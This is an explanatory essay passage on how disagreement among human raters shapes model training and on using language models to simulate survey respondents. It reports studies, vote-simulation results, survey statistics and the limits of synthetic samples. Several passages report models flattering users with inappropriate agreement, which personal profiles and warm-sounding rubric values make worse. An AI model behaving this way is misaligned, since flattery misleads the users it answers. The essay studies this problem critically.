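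A model that gave A to a random 60 per cent of users and B to the rest would reflect the split more closely, but 48 per cent of users would get the answer they liked less, compared with 40 per cent if it always gave A. A model could do better by asking the woman what matters most to her father, or by using what it already knows about her. But personal information can encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

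### Three answers and a compromise

With more than two answers, the highest reward does not always go to the majority's favourite. Add answer C, which recommends a month's trial stay in the care home. Suppose 55 per cent of people rank the answers A, C, B, and 45 per cent rank them C, B, A. For each answer, add up the share of people who prefer it to each of the other two:

- A: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10
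- B: 0.45 + 0 = 0.45
- C: 0.45 + 1 = 1.45

This total is the answer's Borda count, a score from an eighteenth-century voting method. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that with unlimited ratings, the fitted rewards rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes that each answer can have its own score and that raters compare every pair. C therefore gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to C.

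Without B, answer A would have won 55 to 45. Adding B, which nobody ranks first, changed the winner, so whoever chooses the candidate answers has some control over the outcome. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters who understand the method could also influence the result through how they label answers.

A compromise can be a good outcome, and here nobody ranks the trial stay last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the method favours answers that no group strongly objects to and ranks polarising ones lower. That may suit a public information service, but it is less suitable for someone who wants a prayer for a funeral, because a bland message that offends no one would be useless to her.

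### How much people disagree

PRISM is useful for studying disagreement because it links each rating to the person who gave it. Its participants were born in 75 countries, and the researchers encouraged them to discuss their values and controversial subjects. Participants agreed much more about wanting accurate answers than about whose values a model should have. Before the conversations, they rated the importance of various qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with answers spread widely across the scale.

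People still disagreed when they asked the same thing. In one group of nearly identical prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. In the US sample, even the most popular model would have been a participant's first choice among four only 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Some of the variation must come from luck in which answers participants saw, since they discussed different things and saw only a few answers from each model.

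The choice of raters also mattered. When Kirk and colleagues let random groups of 100 white Americans choose a model, the US sample as a whole was at least as satisfied as when representative groups chose, but non-white participants were less satisfied. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the scheme that was worse for those participants.

The model answers that people are given to rate may reflect a narrower range of values than people hold. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers written to reflect different values. Some answers were more traditional and others more secular, and some put security first while others put self-expression first. Choices varied widely within every country. But the English answers of all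 21 language models tested were on the secular and self-expressive side, and matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of people. This figure leaves out cases in which participants chose an ordinary model answer that was also on offer, so it may exaggerate how unhappy people are with existing models.

Raters can choose only from the answers they are shown. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt independently, the set included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time on average. Asking the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60 per cent. Models trained on choices between these more varied answers learned each set of values much better. GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, so the experiment showed that models could learn the values from such data, but it did not show that people would be satisfied.

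Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains ratings from 3,603 people. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree. But ten raters is still a small sample. If 60 per cent of the population prefers A, there is about a 17 per cent chance that most of the ten will choose B.

### Consistency and the choice of principles

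A reasonable objection to relying on people is that they apply principles badly. A tired rater may overlook a rule she applied correctly earlier in the day, while a model doesn't get tired. *Rating the Raters* (2026) provides some support for this objection. On nine of ten questions about hateful comments, such as whether a comment was insulting, nine models agreed with each other more than the human raters did. People agreed more only on the question about genocide.

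Models sometimes disagree with each other. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models received identical instructions for labelling treatment advice, and their average agreement was only 0.118 on a scale where 0 is chance. Models can also agree because they share errors, as they did with forecasts. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings have more noise and less bias than AI ratings. Averaging extra ratings therefore helps more with people than with models.

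Even if the model had no such bias and applied every principle perfectly, somebody would still have to choose the principles. The model would consistently recommend the care home if told to put safety first, and the daily carer if told to put independence first. It would be equally consistent in both cases, so its consistency can't be a reason to prefer one principle to the other.

Even an attractive principle can have unwanted effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a model judge reward flattery. They trained a small model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so the problem lies in particular principles and their wording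 rather than in written principles in general. Someone has to notice the flattery and decide how much warmth to give up to reduce it.

Constitutional AI therefore uses fewer human judgments but makes each one more important, because the person who writes a principle can affect millions of comparisons rather than just one, as a rater does. Anthropic has recognised this, and in its 2023 experiment with Collective Constitutional AI, it trained a model on principles that members of the public proposed.

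Asking the public makes the disagreement easier to deal with, though 60 per cent may still want a principle that the other 40 per cent reject. People can read a short list of principles, argue about it and propose exceptions, such as letting users choose how much weight to give to safety. They can't do this with a reward model's parameters, which may contain the same choice without anyone having written it down.

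## Survey answers simulated by language models

Surveying the public takes time and money. Only about 0.5 to 2 per cent of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. Verasight sells surveys of real people, and some of its competitors now offer answers from language models instead. Gallup, one of the best-known polling companies, has begun to research the idea.

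To simulate a survey, a researcher gives a language model a description of a person, such as a 62-year-old widow in Ohio who goes to church every week, and asks it to answer a question as she would. The description may be a line of personal details or the transcript of a long interview. The researcher repeats this with many descriptions, perhaps a thousand, and analyses the answers like those from an ordinary survey.

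### A vote for every backstory

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, called this method silicon sampling. They took participants' answers about their race, age, ideology, party and other traits from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, and turned them into short first-person backstories. GPT-3 then completed the sentence "In 2016, I voted for", or its equivalent for 2012 and 2020. Its choice matched the participant's reported vote 85 per cent of the time for 2012, 87 per cent for 2016 and 89 per cent for 2020.

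Many of the votes were easy to predict because the backstory usually named the voter's party. GPT-3 was correct for 97 per cent of strong partisans. For independents who leaned towards neither party, it was correct 53 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

The 2020 election is the most informative test because GPT-3's training data ended in 2019. GPT-3 matched individual participants' votes most often that year, but its overall result was the furthest off. It gave Donald Trump 47.2 per cent of the vote, compared with 41.2 per cent among the participants. A simulated poll would have put Joe Biden 6 points ahead when he led this sample by 18. A model can therefore predict most individuals' votes correctly and still get the total wrong, because its errors can favour the same candidate.

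Argyle and colleagues did not claim to simulate particular individuals. They suggested that researchers use silicon samples to try out questions and hypotheses before paying for human respondents. One of their studies cost $29 on GPT-3.

### One answer for a whole group

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with the American public on 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center. For each question, they measured how similar the model's spread of answers was to the public's:

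similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of options on the scale, and W is the average number of steps that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. If people split evenly between "a great deal" and "a fair amount" on a four-point scale, a model that always picks "a great deal" has a W of 0.5 and scores 0.83, even though half the people chose "a fair amount".

Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study, such as Democrats or people over 65, gave answers closer to the general public's than any of the models did. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been trained on preference ratings, matched the public less closely than an earlier model without that training. It typically assigned more than 99 per cent probability to a single answer, and gave Biden an approval rating of over 99 per cent. Telling the models which group to imitate brought their answers slightly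 closer to that group's, but they still matched some groups better than others.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 the traits of 7,530 ANES participants and had it rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly each would feel towards 16 groups, such as Muslims or the Republican Party. The average ratings were fairly close to the real ones, but the ratings again varied too little. The researchers also estimated how ratings depended on traits such as age and income. Of these estimates, 48 per cent differed significantly from those based on real answers. About a third of those pointed in the opposite direction, which could lead a political scientist to conclude that older people liked a group more when they actually liked it less.

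The same prompt also produced noticeably different ratings in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, recommend starting with small, open models because researchers can keep a copy and rerun their work.

### Why a narrow spread looks precise

All these models are now obsolete, but the statistical problem they illustrate is not. Survey researchers judge the precision of an average by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of respondents. If real answers have a standard deviation of 25 and simulated ones have 10, the standard errors for 1,000 respondents are

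25 / √1,000 = 0.79 and 10 / √1,000 = 0.32

The simulated result therefore looks two and a half times as precise as it should. A survey of real people would need 6,250 respondents to reach that precision. If the true average is 50 and the simulated average is 51, the simulated survey's 95 per cent interval runs from 50.4 to 51.6 and excludes the true average. With the correct spread, the interval would run from 49.5 to 52.5 and include it. The simulated average would still contain any error that the simulated respondents share.

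Bisbee and colleagues show how simulated answers could lead a researcher to survey too few people. Suppose a researcher wants a 99 per cent chance of detecting a rise since 2012 in partisans' preference for their own party over the other. Based on ChatGPT's ratings, 33 respondents would be enough, because those ratings exaggerate the change and understate how much people vary. Based on real ratings, the study would need about 300. With only 33 real people, it would miss the change about seven times in ten.

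### What a two-hour interview adds

A richer description of each person might help. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and views. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The study began with GPT-4o, and its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. The model had no access to the answers it had to predict.

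| Source of the prediction | Correct answers | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model with demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reported that the original simulations reproduced people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people did themselves. On that measure, shown in the last column, predicting the most popular answer for everybody already scores 75 per cent. Simulations based on demographic details, as most simulated surveys are, score barely higher.

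A simulation can also match people's answers more often than people match their own earlier answers. If every question had two options and everyone were equally consistent, agreement of 79.5 per cent would mean that people give their usual answer about 88 per cent of the time. A simulation that always gave the usual answer would then match about 88 per cent of answers, so simulations have more room to improve than the table suggests.

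Still, the interviews made a real difference, and they also widened the spread of the simulated answers. The standard deviation was 70 per cent of the real one with demographics alone, and 87 per cent with interviews and survey answers. But the simulations exaggerated the effects in five psychology experiments, typically by a factor of 4.9, and the extra information did not improve predictions of how people would behave in games played for money. GPT-4o, the older model, narrowed the spread very little when given only demographic details, so newer models are not automatically better at matching the real spread.

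Three of the researchers founded a company that develops such simulations after they had designed the study and collected the data. The researchers paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, so the better simulation is not a free replacement for asking people.

### Whole people instead of single answers

A simulation can get every total right and still contain nobody who resembles a real respondent. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, therefore compared complete sets of 100 answers. For each real person they found the most similar simulated person and the most similar other real person, and calculated

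coverage gap = distance to the nearest simulated person / distance to the nearest real person

using the 95th percentile of each distance, so that the result reflects the people whom the simulation represents worst. A value of 1 means that the simulated people are as good a match as another sample of real people would be.

| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | ANES, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
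| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| A statistical model that also links pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Drawing each answer separately produces some implausible people, such as an atheist who prays daily, but the results were still closer to the real respondents than those of any of the six models. The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because both statistical methods used the real answers and the models did not. The six models were also fairly small or did little reasoning. Stronger models and more reasoning narrowed the gap in some cases, but no version matched the method that links pairs of questions. Some models produced too many typical people, and others produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent.

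Using several models may not restore the missing variety. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a task in which people list words that begin with a given letter. Many produced a plausible number of words on average, but people varied more than any single model or a pool of models.

### Training a simulator on real and synthetic replies

Developers also build user simulators, models that imitate the people who use a website or chatbot. Wu and Khatua's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes HumanLM, a Stanford project in which researchers spent a month trying to train one on synthetic replies. In one example, a Reddit user asked whether politics and social media were ruining people's lives. Models gave a balanced answer or, with a better prompt, took a side but gave much the same reasons every time. Real users mocked the question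 or objected that only privileged people can ignore politics.

The researchers trained one model on 10,000 synthetic replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same method and amount of computing. The reward was higher when a model's reply resembled the one in the data. The reward rose steadily for the model trained on synthetic replies but hardly changed for the one trained on real replies.

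To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured how predictable each reply was to a third model, Qwen3-8B, by averaging the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token. Replies from GPT-4o-mini fell in the same narrow, high-probability range as Qwen's own. Real replies spread over a much wider range that reached far lower probabilities. Wu and Khatua show the difference in width on a graph but don't quantify it.

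Some of that extra width probably comes from typing errors and slang, which reveal little about opinions. The flat reward is also ambiguous, because if a post could draw a hundred different replies, even a perfect simulator would seldom produce the particular one in the data. But the practical warning is sound, because a developer who tested the method only on synthetic replies would have thought it worked.

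### New questions, small groups and recent events

The evidence supports a weaker version of the common claim that models cannot yet predict opinions on new questions, in small groups or after recent events.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, 2026) gave three open models each respondent's answers to one part of a Taiwanese election survey and had them predict that person's answers to new questions. The models were right 52 per cent of the time, within 6 points of a conventional statistical model trained on people from the same population. But accuracy ranged from 67 per cent on partisan attitudes to 23 per cent on Taiwan's sovereignty, though differences in the number of options may explain part of this range. A pollster who knew only the average would have trusted the results on sovereignty, one of the most important subjects in Taiwanese politics, far too much.

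For *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff invited other researchers to submit questions, then put them to 2,000 American adults and a matching simulated sample. They concluded that the simulation failed to reproduce people's response patterns on both political and non-political subjects. Verasight, which published the report, has a commercial interest in that conclusion. However, Park and colleagues cite evidence that models can predict the results of some experiments they have not seen. Models can therefore predict the answers to some new questions well, but a researcher can't reliably tell which questions without asking people.

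Accuracy also varies between groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study of Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian respondents, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. Interviews may reduce such differences. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points when the model had both interviews and survey answers. The consistency of people's own answers also differed by 5.2 points between groups.

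Ordinary surveys also measure small groups poorly. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the population, a survey of 1,000 people will include about 20 of its members, and a result near 50 per cent will have a standard error of 11 points. A simulation that is typically off by 8 points would be more accurate. With 100 members, the standard error falls to 5 points, and the survey is more accurate. However, researchers can't know how far off the simulation is until they have surveyed enough members of the group.

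Recent events are the hardest case to test. Even a model that has been told about a new event has to predict people's reactions from how they reacted to similar ones. GPT-3's results for 2020 show that old loyalties can predict much of the response, but that the predicted total can still be off. Park and colleagues' results do not show whether a model can predict reactions to new events, because they used a 2026 model to predict answers from 2024. In a fair test, researchers would publish simulated answers about a surprising event before anyone surveyed the public.

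For now, the most sensible use of simulation is alongside real answers. Imagine a panel of 1,000 people who have already given interviews. A researcher asks 200 of them a new question, has a model predict the answers of all 1,000, and uses the 200 real answers to correct the average prediction. If real answers have a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.6 with well-scaled predictions, the standard error is

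√(15² / 1,000 + 20² / 200) ≈ 1.5

where 15 is the standard deviation of the predictions and 20 that of their errors. The 200 answers alone would give 1.8, so the model is worth about 80 extra respondents. The correction also removes the model's average bias, which a wholly simulated survey can't do.

### Predicting an answer and having the right to give it

These are all problems of accuracy, and better models or more interviews may solve them. Another objection is that even a perfect prediction of people's answers is not the same as people giving those answers themselves.

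Whether this matters depends on what the answer is for. A company that wants to know which of two shampoos will sell could rely on a perfect prediction, and its customers would lose nothing. But a landlord who wants to enter a tenant's flat while she is out needs her permission, and he doesn't have it until she gives it, even if he knows for certain that she would agree. Asking also gives her the chance to refuse or to set conditions, such as keeping the cat in.

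Votes work in a similar way. If the owners of a block of flats have to decide whether to spend €40,000 on a new roof, a perfect simulation might produce the same result as a meeting, but those who opposed the roof would have to pay for a decision they had no part in. With real models, whoever chooses the model and the prompt could also influence the outcome, and an owner whose vote the model got wrong might never find out. Similarly, if a developer has a model simulate the public's choice of principles for a chatbot, the simulation could help draft the options, but it would not give the developer the public's approval.

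Surveys are themselves predictions from samples. A pollster who hears from 1 per cent of the people she contacts gives extra weight to the kinds of people who rarely answer, and so in effect predicts what the others would have said. If a simulation measured opinion as accurately as a survey and cost less, there would be little reason to prefer the survey. But this doesn't justify simulating a vote, because an election counts the votes people cast rather than estimating public opinion. Officials don't give young voters extra weight to make up for those who stayed at home.

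Samples can have authority. Twelve jurors can convict someone on behalf of a whole country because the law gives them that power, and they have to hear the evidence before they use it. People could in principle give a model similar power. For example, the owners of the flats could vote to let it decide on small repairs. The model's authority would then come from their actual vote, and they could take it back.

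Another reply is that people often have no settled opinion before someone asks. Park and colleagues' participants changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, so some survey answers may reflect little more than a person's mood that day. That weakens the case for using surveys as a standard of accuracy. But it is a reason to ask people when making decisions, because being asked prompts them to think and to talk to each other. The flat owners may have no view about the roof until they see the estimates and hear from the family on the top floor. Bisbee and colleagues worry that simulated opinion could perpetuate past views because it relies on what people have already written.

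Sometimes a prediction is the best anyone can do. If a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, her family and doctors have to judge what she would want, and a model that had read her letters might help them. If she wakes up and can decide, the doctors should ask her, even if they are sure of the answer.
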